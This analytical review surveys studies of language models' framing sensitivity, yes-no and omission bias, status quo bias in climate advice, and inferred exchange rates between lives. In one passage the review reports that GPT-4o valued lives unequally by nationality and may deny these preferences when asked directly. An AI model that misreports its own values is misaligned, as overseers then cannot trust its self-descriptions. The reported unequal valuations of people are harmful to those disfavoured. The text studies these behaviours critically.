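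This looks like the reverse of the disease problem, in which the loss wording favours the gamble. In the disease problem, though, the wording applies to both options, whereas the advice prompts describe a single option by its chance of success or failure and don't say what will happen if the person does nothing. The prompts are more like a doctor quoting either the survival rate or the death rate of a treatment. Psychologists call this attribute framing, and it can occur without the curved value function of prospect theory.

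Some of the change in advice may also be reasonable. A person who writes that an investment has a 40 percent chance of failing may already doubt it, and a good adviser could take this into account. Sher and McKenzie's idea of information leakage fits this case better than the disease problem, because the wording appears to come from the person who has to decide. It actually came from a template, but the models had no information indicating this.

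The "neutral" prompts give the estimated probability of a positive outcome, so they name the favourable result, just as the gain wording does. They therefore don't show which wording distorted the advice. If the neutral and gain prompts produced the same advice, this wouldn't prove that the gain wording was harmless. Zhang and colleagues recognise this and treat comparisons with the neutral wording as secondary.

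The models also rated the risk of each step from 1 to 5, and their ratings averaged 0.285 points higher under the loss wording. The difference was 0.535 points when the chance of success was 20 percent and 0.109 points when it was 80 percent. This may be because the loss wording mentions an 80 percent chance of failure in the first case and a 20 percent chance in the second. Three human raters also assessed the written answers without knowing which wording had produced each one, and their risk ratings averaged 3.51 for the loss wording and 3.24 for the gain wording.

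### Putting probabilities in a standard form

Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so Zhang and colleagues checked how much of the change was due to chance. They rewrote 32 of the situations in a conversational style and gave each prompt three times to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers to the same prompt disagreed in 7.1 percent of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss wordings disagreed in 34.3 percent.

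They then tried to prevent the disagreement by rewriting the probabilities in one standard form. Whichever wording the user had chosen, the prompt gave both probabilities in a single sentence, for example a 60 percent probability of a positive outcome and a 40 percent probability of no positive outcome. They paired each model's first answer to one wording with its first answer to the other, then did the same for the later answers. The share of pairs that disagreed fell from 34.2 percent to 6.7 percent.

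The rewriting turns the gain and loss prompts into the same prompt, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The remaining 6.7 percent is about how often the models give different answers to the same prompt anyway. The rewriting leaves the models as sensitive to wording as they were before.

Zhang and colleagues also told the models to identify both probabilities and to ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively. Even then, the answers differed in 22.8 percent of the matched pairs. The models could have worked out the missing probability by subtracting the stated one from 100, so poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain the differences.

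Someone who wants dependable advice may not care whether it comes from changing the model or the prompt. Standardising probabilities in the prompt takes little effort and no retraining. But the software has to recognise which numbers are probabilities and what their complements are, which is easier in a one-line question about an investment than in a long briefing about a flood. The standard sentence also has to mention one outcome first. Zhang and colleagues put the favourable one first, and the opposite order might lead to different advice. They also point out that consistent advice can still be bad.

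### Reasoning models and money

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people in the United States on three pairs of money gambles. They distinguished reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems, from conversational models, which lack this training.

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
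|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Each pair also had a loss version, in which the same sums could be lost instead of won. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.14 for people. Ge and colleagues also reported that the reasoning models were insensitive to the frame and the conversational models highly sensitive to it.

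But "frame" has an unusual meaning here, because winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same outcome. These gambles therefore can't test description invariance. Ge and colleagues counted a model as consistent if its choice reversed when the wins became losses. An agent that maximises expected payoff would reverse its choice in the second pair, where it gambles to win $5,000 but accepts the certain loss of $3,500.

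Other agents score well on this measure for worse reasons. The 1992 version of prospect theory, with its distorted probabilities included, predicts that a person will take the certain $3,500 gain but gamble on the loss. This choice reverses too, so the person gets a perfect score for that pair. A group of people who split evenly in both versions also gets a perfect score. A cautious agent that takes the certain option both times gets the lowest possible score, although expected utility theory allows both choices. This way of scoring may help to explain why people seemed less sensitive to the frame than the conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

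Closeness to expected payoff is therefore better evidence than the consistency score, since a reference point doesn't affect an agent that values every dollar equally. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in a small model, Qwen3-4B, when it reasoned before answering. It treated probabilities almost at face value and showed little loss aversion in coin tosses that mixed gains and losses. Reasoning also made models from several families comply better with the axioms of expected utility. But it didn't protect against every influence. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to feel afraid, it refused almost every gamble.

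Training in mathematical reasoning probably causes the difference. Ge and colleagues compared related versions of the same open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical counterpart, and the versions trained for reasoning were consistently closer to maximising expected payoff. In the Olmo 3 family, the difference was already present after the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and later stages had no systematic effect. The paired versions may differ in other ways, so these comparisons aren't proof. But simply asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation didn't have the same effect, and often left it further from maximising expected payoff than asking for a one-sentence explanation did.

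### Why the results differ

Gemini 2.5 Pro was insensitive to the frame in the money study, but its advice changed with the frame in 32.6 percent of cases in the advice study. GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4 percent of cases, although the closely related GPT-5.1 did very well in the money study.

One reason is that the advice study let models answer "uncertain". Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed between yes and no in only 0.21 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 1.47 percent, so almost all of their changes involved "uncertain". A forced choice can conceal a lot, as Jev's choices show. Here it would have hidden some of the changes and turned others into reversals, but we can't tell from the results how many.

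The money gambles also gave the models everything they needed to calculate an answer. The advice prompts mentioned a 60 percent chance of a positive outcome, but usually not how good that outcome would be or how bad failure would be. A model can't calculate the expected value of signing a settlement from that, so it has to guess the missing values, and the wording may influence its guesses. High stakes may matter too, but no experiment has varied the stakes while keeping the amount of information the same.

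Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, offers some support for this explanation. He gave models worded scenarios with three options of equal expected value, and found that wording still affected reasoning models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on. When he reduced the scenarios to mathematics, the pattern predicted by prospect theory disappeared in both models he tested this way, GPT-4o and o3. But some of his frames changed the facts as well as the wording. In a sports scenario, the gain version described a tied game and the loss version a team trailing by 15 points. Across all models, the share choosing the riskiest tactic rose from 0.8 percent in the gain version to 85.6 percent in the loss version, possibly because taking risks is a sensible strategy for a team that is behind.

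Whether the options are tied may also matter. The two programmes in the disease problem are equal on average, so an agent that maximises expected survivors could choose based on the wording without reducing the expected number. Each pair in the money study had a better option, though in one case by only 10 cents. A reasoning model might therefore be unaffected by wording in those gambles and still be swayed by it in the disease problem. Chandramouli and Gernand left reasoning models out, partly because the money study had found them insensitive to wording. A better test would give reasoning models the same mirrored problems, with and without an "uncertain" answer. It should include the strongest models of late 2026, which none of these studies covers.

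### Moral cases

The outbreak is the only problem in the three main studies that offers a choice between certain deaths and a gamble with lives. Other studies use more varied moral cases, but they change the wording in other ways. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral dilemmas, conflicts between personal obligations, medical triage cases and court cases to emphasise particular values, the near or distant future, or vivid details. Their main tests used three small open models. On average, the rewriting reversed 28.6 percent of decisions.

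This number may overstate the problem for two reasons. Paraphrases without any deliberate framing reversed about 18 percent of decisions. Hwang and colleagues also wrote the frames to favour whichever option the model had originally rejected, so the figure measures how easily someone could push a model towards a different decision. In moral dilemmas, emphasising values reversed between 33 and 43 percent of decisions, compared with 12 to 14 percent for paraphrases. Vivid wording had hardly more effect than a paraphrase.

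The form of the answer matters in moral cases too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on everyday disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Changes to the instructions and the required answer format reversed more verdicts than any other change in the study, while small edits to the text had little effect.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models to allocate treatment between two patients who differed only in whether they had behaved in a way that harms health. The models usually took a third option, a random decision, whether the prompt called it deciding randomly, flipping a coin or leaving it to chance. They took it less often when the prompt called it declining to choose, but still in a majority of trials. If the models had been required to pick a patient, the results would have shown a preference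 for one of them.

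## What preferences remain when a model's answers no longer depend on gain or loss wording?

A language model can give the same answer under every wording and still favour inaction, the present policy or one group of patients. Researchers therefore need to measure both how much its answers change with the wording and which options it favours.

Suppose we ask a model whether it approves of diverting the river in the flood example, and in separate runs whether it opposes this. It answers "yes" to the first question 30 percent of the time and "no" to the second 90 percent of the time. Both answers favour the diversion, so we can call their shares p₊ and p₋. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, turns such a pair into two numbers:

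z = p₊ + p₋ − 1,

b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z is the lean, which runs from −1 (always against the diversion) to 1 (always for it), and b is the effect of the wording. This model has a z of 0.2 and a b of −0.6, so it leans slightly towards diverting the river and tends strongly to answer "no". Another model might favour the diversion 10 percent of the time under both questions, which gives it a b of 0 and a z of −0.8. It would pass any test of consistency, but it would nearly always let 100 people drown to spare 60.

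### Inaction and the answer "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from inaction more leniently than equal harm from action. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found more of it in models than in people. They gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models, which Dolan (2025) lists in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought, and in these the models were more altruistic than people. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In these the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people, whether or not acting would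 have broken a moral rule.

When the question is "Should I act?", a bias towards inaction and a bias towards saying "no" lead to the same answer. In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and found both biases. Most models were biased towards "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice, while people showed no such bias. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, gave the same two results.

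Not every model avoids acting. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two OpenAI models 1,000 times each on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever saves five people and kills one. GPT-4o said "yes" to pulling it in 41.5 percent of its answers, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did so in 99.2 percent. When saving the five meant pushing a man to his death, the figures were 0 percent for GPT-4o and 40.1 percent for o1-mini. But "yes" always meant acting, so we can't tell from these results whether a model favored acting or tended to answer "yes".

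Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text didn't show them strongly, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both. They concluded that the biases likely come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. The comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't identify which part of the fine-tuning is responsible. One plausible cause is rewarding answers that people rate highly. A rater who sees one answer to one wording can't tell that the model would have advised the opposite under another.

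Some fine-tuning methods include a reference point. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced in 2024, trains a model on answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. It scores each answer by how much more likely it is than under the original model, and compares this score with a reference point, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the original on average. KTO then passes the difference through an S-shaped curve, and developers can weight desirable and undesirable answers differently. But KTO applies this curve to the model's answers, not to the lives or money the answers are about, so a model trained this way need not be loss-averse about deaths.

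### Word, position or verdict?

Huang's study is partly a response to the finding about "no". A printed "no" is a particular word, appears in a particular place on the page, and rejects whatever the question proposed. Swapping "approve" for "oppose" changes the answer but doesn't show which of these three properties caused the change.

Huang varied the effects of answer position, word and verdict independently, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Running the models with different amounts of reasoning gave 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials. Half of the yes-no questions printed "yes" first and half printed "no" first. A preference that reverses with the printed order must come from position, while one that persists comes from the word or the verdict. To separate the word from the verdict, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels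 such as A and B and varied which label stood for which verdict.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91 on a scale where −1 is the strongest possible pull towards "no". Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position at the end of the list. With "no" printed first, the pull would be about −0.49. When A and B replaced the words, the model's preference for one verdict over the other was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, so it had no general reluctance to approve of things.

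GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost the reverse pattern. Its bias in the ordinary yes-no test was only −0.08, so a standard audit would have rated it among the best. With neutral labels, however, it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever proposition the question contained. Huang found the same tendency with several other sets of labels. Swapping "approve" and "oppose" and changing the printed order can't isolate this tendency, because "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict.

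The short version of Huang's result, that yes-no bias is an artefact of words and order, holds for the models with the largest apparent bias but fails for several of the newest. Huang's main results don't test Cheung and colleagues' other finding, omission bias, because Huang sorted the two options in each dilemma by whether they follow cost-benefit reasoning or a moral rule, and either option can involve acting. Cheung and colleagues also found that models were more sensitive to wording than people in their dilemmas, but *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats whether this is true more generally as an open question.

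### When a strong lean looks like consistency

A small effect of wording can mean that the model ignores the wording, or that it has such a firm opinion that no wording could change its answer. Huang separates these cases with a formula:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s),

p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, which Huang estimated from ratings on numerical scales instead of yes-no answers. m is the model's susceptibility to the wording, and s is how much it hedges. If m and s are both 0.2, a model whose stance on a dilemma is 0 favours one course 73 percent of the time under one wording and 27 percent under the other. On a dilemma where its stance is 0.9, the figures are 99.6 and 97.1 percent. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but a test made up of dilemmas like the second would detect almost no effect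 of wording.

GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash both showed little apparent yes-no bias. The choice of word hardly affected GPT-5.4-mini's answers, even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis lay near its point of indifference. Only three dilemmas lay near that point for Gemini 3 Flash, and in the fit its low apparent bias came from two large pulls in opposite directions, one towards "no" and one towards whatever came first.

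Models do seem to have a stance that doesn't depend on the wording. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it, 97.5 percent of the answers committed to a course of action, and two families of judge models agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers they both scored. The median correlation between these stances and the numerical ratings was 0.87. Gemini 3 Flash ordered the dilemmas differently from the other models, and its order held across differently worded scales. So we can measure a model's lean, but a single yes-no question is a poor way to do it.

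### Keeping the present policy

Status quo bias and omission bias often favor the same choice, because the present arrangement usually continues if nobody acts. But when a policy will lapse unless somebody renews it, status quo bias favors renewing it and omission bias favors letting it lapse. *CogBias* (2026) credits Ritov and Baron with separating the two biases in people in 1992.

The largest test of status quo bias in models concerns climate advice. Anthropocene Magazine describes the 2026 study by Seth Wynes of the University of Waterloo and colleagues, who gave at least six models a total of 54,888 prompts. In the policy questions, cutting emissions conflicted with another aim, such as animal welfare, biodiversity or consumer freedom, and the researchers varied which option was the present policy. One version asked whether to implement a new policy that would reduce emissions but harm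 a threatened species, and another asked whether to repeal a policy that already did both. On average, the models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping things as they were than making a change. This bias appeared whether the present policy was good or bad for the climate, and the most recent models still had it.

The strength of this preference depends on what the 7.5 compares. If models always recommended either keeping or changing the policy, and recommended keeping it 7.5 times as often, they recommended keeping it about 88 percent of the time. The figure could also be an odds ratio, comparing the odds that a model supports a policy already in force with the odds that it supports the same policy as a proposal. In that case, if the preference were equally strong whichever policy was in force, models would recommend keeping the present policy about 73 percent of the time. Either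 would be a large effect, but the magazine's wording doesn't show which is meant.

Wynes and colleagues in effect ran Bostrom and Ord's reversal test on the models by proposing both a change and its opposite. The models tended to reject both. Transition costs may justify some of these rejections, since a sensible adviser might assume such costs exist even if a one-sentence prompt doesn't mention them.

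The two example questions also have a weakness that Huang's method would expose. Answering "no" to either "Should we implement this?" or "Should we repeal it?" keeps the present policy and requires no action, so a preference for the present policy, for inaction or for the word "no" would produce the same answers. Asking "Should we keep this policy?" would separate a preference for the word "no" from the other two. Asking about a policy that is about to expire would separate those two from each other, because keeping the policy would then require action.

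Other factors also influence the shopping advice in the study. Models were four times more likely to recommend an electric car to users who said they had owned one before, and recommended electric cars more often to users from regions where many people drive them. This could be deference to the user's present habits, flattery, or a reasonable guess about what suits the person. In almost every region, the models still recommended electric cars less often than people there buy them. Wynes and colleagues suggest that the training data may be out of date, in which case the models' advice reflects the status quo of a few years ago.

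### A preference for people or for places in a list

The position of the options matters even more when researchers want to know whether a model favours certain people. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an experiment by Takemoto in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model has to decide who survives. They used the same small model, LLaMa2-7B-chat, and 50,000 scenarios. With the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model appeared to favour larger groups, the elderly, men, and people of high status. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model either gave no valid answer or nearly always chose (B), and its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed.

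Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's scenarios had spread the characteristics unevenly between the two labels, which can make a model seem to have a preference it doesn't have. Suppose a model always picks the second option, and the second option saves the older people in 60 percent of scenarios. The model will seem to favour the elderly by 60 to 40, even though age had no effect on its choices. When they balanced the scenarios, some models no longer had significant preferences on several of the characteristics. An unbalanced questionnaire would also give misleading results for models newer than LLaMa2-7B-chat, which is long obsolete.

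*Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (Xu, Yan and Zhu, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, in 50,400 trials. In two of the four dilemmas, the model chose whom to protect, with room for only one person in a car on a snowy night or a boat at sea. In the other two, it chose whom to harm, by throwing somebody out of a sinking hot-air balloon or hitting somebody with a car whose brakes had failed. The people differed in age, gender, clothing, colour, race, looks or disability, or in two of these.

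Overall, the models favoured people described as modestly dressed, Black, good-looking or disabled, and disfavoured those described as luxuriously dressed, "yellow", unpleasant-looking or non-disabled. Open models favoured Black, African, disabled and androgynous people more strongly than closed ones did. Preferences were similar across the protective dilemmas but not across the harmful ones. In the balloon dilemma, the models mostly chose to throw out the 70-year-old or the person in luxury clothes, while in the failed-brakes dilemma they mostly chose to hit the 8-year-old or the modestly dressed person.

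If the prompts listed the descriptions in the same order as the paper, a habit of choosing by position could explain much of this pattern. Xu and colleagues don't describe shuffling the order. In the paper, "modest", "Black" and "good-looking" come first in their groups, and "luxury", "yellow" and "unpleasant-looking" come last. The victims in the balloon, 70 and "luxury", are last in their groups, and the victims of the car, 8 and "modest", are first. Position couldn't explain the preference for disabled people, who come second in a group of two.

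The models also often declined to name anybody, most of all when the people differed in gender, colour or race. Xu and colleagues calculated preferences only from the answers that named somebody, so an apparently strong racial preference may rest on a minority of answers. The protective and harmful dilemmas also have different outcomes, because rescuing one person of three leaves two behind, while throwing one out of the balloon saves two. The difference between these dilemmas is therefore not a gain-loss framing effect.

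### How many lives for one life?

A more elaborate method infers values from thousands of small choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which state of the world they preferred. They put every question in both orders and pooled the answers. Then they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the values that best fitted

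P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model's choices were arbitrary, no set of utilities would predict them well. For the larger models, the utilities predicted them better. Circular preferences also became rarer with size, falling below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

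U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

When two countries share the same a, the exchange rate between their citizens is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. For GPT-4o, this gave roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also placed Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. These preferences plainly violate anonymity, and the model may deny having them if asked directly.

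The ordering is better supported than the exact ratio. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 2 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200, so a modest difference in utility becomes a large ratio of lives. A gap of 2.3a produces a ratio of ten to one, and a gap of 0.9a produces about two and a half to one.

Like the disease problem, the questions were also incomplete. Each option stated that some people had been saved, but not what happened to the people in the other option. One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o and got an exchange rate of about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life. When the critic added who would die to each option, the rate fell to 1.7. In the same test, the rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The team replied that it had meant the options as separate pieces of news, judged against an assumed baseline, and that letting models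 reason first brought the rates much closer to one. When other researchers allowed GPT-4o a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally whatever the nationality. A forced choice can evidently produce an unequal exchange rate even when the model has only a slight inclination, or none that it would act on.

Arctotherium later applied a similar procedure to newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the exchange rates, including those between lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Paraphrasing the prompt had a much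 smaller effect than changing the task, so a model can pass every rewording test and still value people differently in an essay than in a news story.

The Center for AI Safety now applies the approach to recent models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in its *AI Values Dashboard*. It asks every question with the options in both orders and counts a tie when the model's choice flips with position. But the dashboard ranks prominent people, companies and countries by which ones a model trusts or would support, and trusting a country's influence is different from valuing its citizens' lives.

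It is also unclear how much these utilities affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work when an outcome they rank highly is at stake, such as the rescue of people from a particular country or religion. The main result, from blind comparisons of quality, was null. This is mildly reassuring about effort, but a model asked to allocate ambulances would be making the kind of choice that Mazeika and colleagues used to infer the preferences.

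### Does consistency remove a lean?

A model can still lean toward one option after the wording stops affecting its answers. The model at the start of this section favoured diverting the river 30 percent of the time under one question and 90 percent under the other. It could become consistent by settling on 30, 60 or 90 percent for both questions, which would give it a lean of −0.4, 0.2 or 0.8. Averaging over both questions gives 60 percent, which cancels the effect of the wording and leaves the lean unchanged.

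The closest we have to an experiment is Huang's comparison of the same model with and without reasoning. At maximum reasoning, Claude Opus 5 became more consistent across the rating scales and its yes-no bias shrank by 0.28, while its stances on the dilemmas moved by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. Reasoning therefore removed much of this model's inconsistency but barely changed its moral leanings. In GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning reduced the pull towards the affirmative verdict from 0.42 to 0.22, while the ordinary yes-no score stayed flat. That pull is a response to the form of the question, so the reduction is weak evidence about the model's opinion of the dilemmas.

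There is less evidence that consistency entrenches a bias. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences are more coherent and more alike across models. GPT-4o's unequal exchange rates show that coherent preferences can still be partial, as the fixed reference points had already shown in theory. They don't show that inequality grows with coherence, and the report that reasoning brings the rates closer to 1 suggests the opposite. More capable models may not even have more stable preferences across tasks. Among the five models Trhlik and colleagues tested, country preferences changed least in the small Llama 3.1 8B, with significant differences in 15 of 60 comparisons between contexts, and most in Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 33 of 60.

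The direct test would be to train a model to ignore gain and loss wording, then compare how it treats groups, inaction and the present policy before and after. None of these studies did that, but Mazeika and colleagues trained a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizen assembly, with members based on American census profiles. The training reduced the model's political bias, including in situations it hadn't covered. So developers can change a model's lean deliberately, but they have to decide which preferences to train towards. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that correcting a cognitive bias requires first choosing how to correct it.

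## Is there an impartial way to settle on one description?

When someone chooses the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other, an adviser who settles on either answer has to overrule one of that person's choices. Economists face this problem whenever they try to infer people's preferences from their choices, and some have looked for a rule that resolves it without relying on the adviser's own taste. Writers in another tradition ignore the conflicting choices and ask what people would want if they didn't know whom the decision would help.

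### Counting only what every frame agrees on

The most cautious rule accepts a preference only if the person has it under every frame. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, state the idea precisely. In standard theory, a choice depends only on the set A of available options. They add a frame f, meaning observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. The person's choice is then c(A, f), and x ranks above y only if

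c({x, y}, f) = x for every frame f.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) independently developed a similar theory and used it to judge people's welfare. In their version, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on the menu. They prove that these rankings can't form a cycle, however erratic the choices are, and that any other criterion that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options.

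We can apply this to the agent that let two advisers' wordings talk it down from 221 certain survivors to 173.

| Certain survivors on offer | Choice in "saved" wording | Choice in "die" wording | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 or fewer | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble is better |
| 173 to 221 | Certain programme | Gamble | None |
| 222 or more | Certain programme | Certain programme | Certain programme is better |

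The original problem offers 200 certain survivors, so the rule gives no answer. With the stronger curves that Imai and colleagues found, the range in which the rule gives no ranking would stretch from about 117 to about 261. The rule ranks 221 certain survivors above 173, so by this rule the agent's two swaps together lead to a worse result, but the rule can't show that either swap alone is a mistake.

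Bernheim and Rangel would narrow such gaps by disregarding choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into traffic after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. A person who read "200 saved" as "at least 200" has also misunderstood the options, so a planner could disregard that choice. But this doesn't help with people who understood both wordings and still changed their minds.

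The rule also assumes that we can tell frames from facts. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if a planner made the choice on the person's behalf. A car's colour is a feature of the option because it stays the same whoever picks the car, whereas the time at which a person chooses is a feature of the act of choosing and so is part of the frame. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* disputes how both theories treat frames, arguing that frames matter for welfare even when the person had no control over them.

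Salant and Rubinstein themselves doubt that choices reveal well-being. They describe someone who picks the best of the first few options they notice. If the number of options this person considers varies, x ranks above y only when x is both better and more noticeable, so a better option that people tend to overlook never ranks higher.

Agreement across frames doesn't make a preference impartial either. An official who would save their own town under every wording has an unambiguous but partial preference. The official also still has to act when the rule gives no ranking. If they keep whichever programme is already running, the status quo still determines the choice.

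### Removing the estimated biases

A bolder approach is to estimate how far prospect theory's distortions have influenced a person's choices and then subtract them. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, examines a version that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001. It has three steps:

1. Fit the 1992 version of prospect theory to the person's choices. This yields a value curve, a loss-aversion factor and a set of distorted probabilities.
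2. Keep the curve, but discard the loss aversion and the distortion.
3. Use the curve as the utility function in an ordinary expected utility calculation, and recommend the option with the highest score.

The attraction is that the adviser seems to take the person's goals as given and to correct only how they pursue them.

In the disease problem, however, the preference still reverses after this correction, because the reversal comes from diminishing sensitivity, which the procedure keeps as part of the person's values. To get a single answer, the adviser must also choose the reference point, which determines the answer, or straighten the value curve, which makes the options tie.

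Thoma criticises the procedure while granting that expected utility theory is the right standard of rationality and that prospect theory describes people correctly. One of her objections is that the fitted curve may not capture everything a person cares about. Suppose one investor cares only about money, while another also cares about the probability of avoiding any loss. They could make the same choices, so an economist who had only those choices to go on couldn't tell them apart and would fit the same model to both. Removing the loss aversion might correct a mistake by the first investor but would override something the second one values.

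Thoma's other objection is that the procedure imposes risk neutrality. She imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally, however many he has eaten. He takes 47 cookies for certain over an even chance of 0 or 100, and would prefer the gamble only if the certain offer fell below 45. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, also values every cookie equally but prefers the gamble to any certain offer below 50. Thoma thinks neither is irrational, and both can satisfy all the axioms of expected utility. They have the same goal but different attitudes to risk. An adviser who made the Cookie Monster choose as his cousin does wouldn't help him pursue his goal any better.

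The procedure does something similar to people whose choices violate expected utility. It assumes that they were trying to be risk-neutral about what they value, and treats all their remaining caution as error. Thoma would instead look for the expected utility model closest to the person's actual preferences, so that a cautious person is still modelled as cautious. This seems a better way to respect someone's attitude to risk, but it doesn't settle the disease problem for a person who has given one answer under each wording, because a risk-averse model fits one answer and a risk-seeking model fits the other. Including more of the person's choices could break the tie, but the result might then depend on how many of those choices were worded in terms of deaths.

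### When does a loss count as real?

Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, leave this judgement to the planner and show how much depends on it. They write a person's welfare as

u(x) + y + π × v(x, r),

where x is the amount of some good, y is spending on everything else, and v is the extra gain or loss the person perceives relative to the reference point r. Setting π to 1 treats the perceived loss as part of the person's welfare, and setting it to 0 treats it as a bias.

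Reck and Seibold's example is retirement in Germany, where the official "normal" retirement age serves as a reference point. Workers born in 1946 were roughly thirty times more likely to retire in the month they reached that age than a smooth pattern would predict. They estimated, in euros per worker, what two reforms would do to total welfare, including the pension system's finances.

| Reform | If the loss is a bias | If the loss is real |
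|---|---|---|
| Raise the normal retirement age from 65 to 66 | +7,638 | +8,749 |
| Raise the yearly bonus for retiring later from 6% to 10.4% | +8,219 | −523 |

The first reform looks good whether the loss is a bias or real. If it is a bias, workers have been retiring too early to avoid it, and the higher age counteracts this. If it is real, the higher age means fewer years of work feel like a loss of leisure. A larger bonus also makes people work longer, but it leaves the reference point at 65. The extra years therefore feel like a loss, and whether the reform is worthwhile depends on whether that loss is real.

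Evidence about how losses feel can inform this decision. Reck and Seibold cite a 2006 study by Kermer and colleagues, which found that people expect losses to hurt more than they do, which would make some loss aversion a mistake. But they also cite later psychological and brain research suggesting that the pain is real.

Their results don't apply directly to the disease problem, because they cover only riskless choices and largely leave out diminishing sensitivity. The question behind π still applies, but it concerns the people at risk more than the official. A family's grief may be a reason to count a death as worse than an accountant's table suggests, but that grief doesn't depend on whether the briefing says people will be "saved" or will "die".

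### Not knowing who you will be

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a standpoint from which the decider's own habits of choice hardly matter. In 1953 he described an impartial observer who imagines having an equal chance of being each person in society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If there are n people and Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility under policy x, an observer who maximises expected utility ranks policies by

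(1/n) × Σ Uᵢ(x).

This is average utility. For a fixed population, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total.

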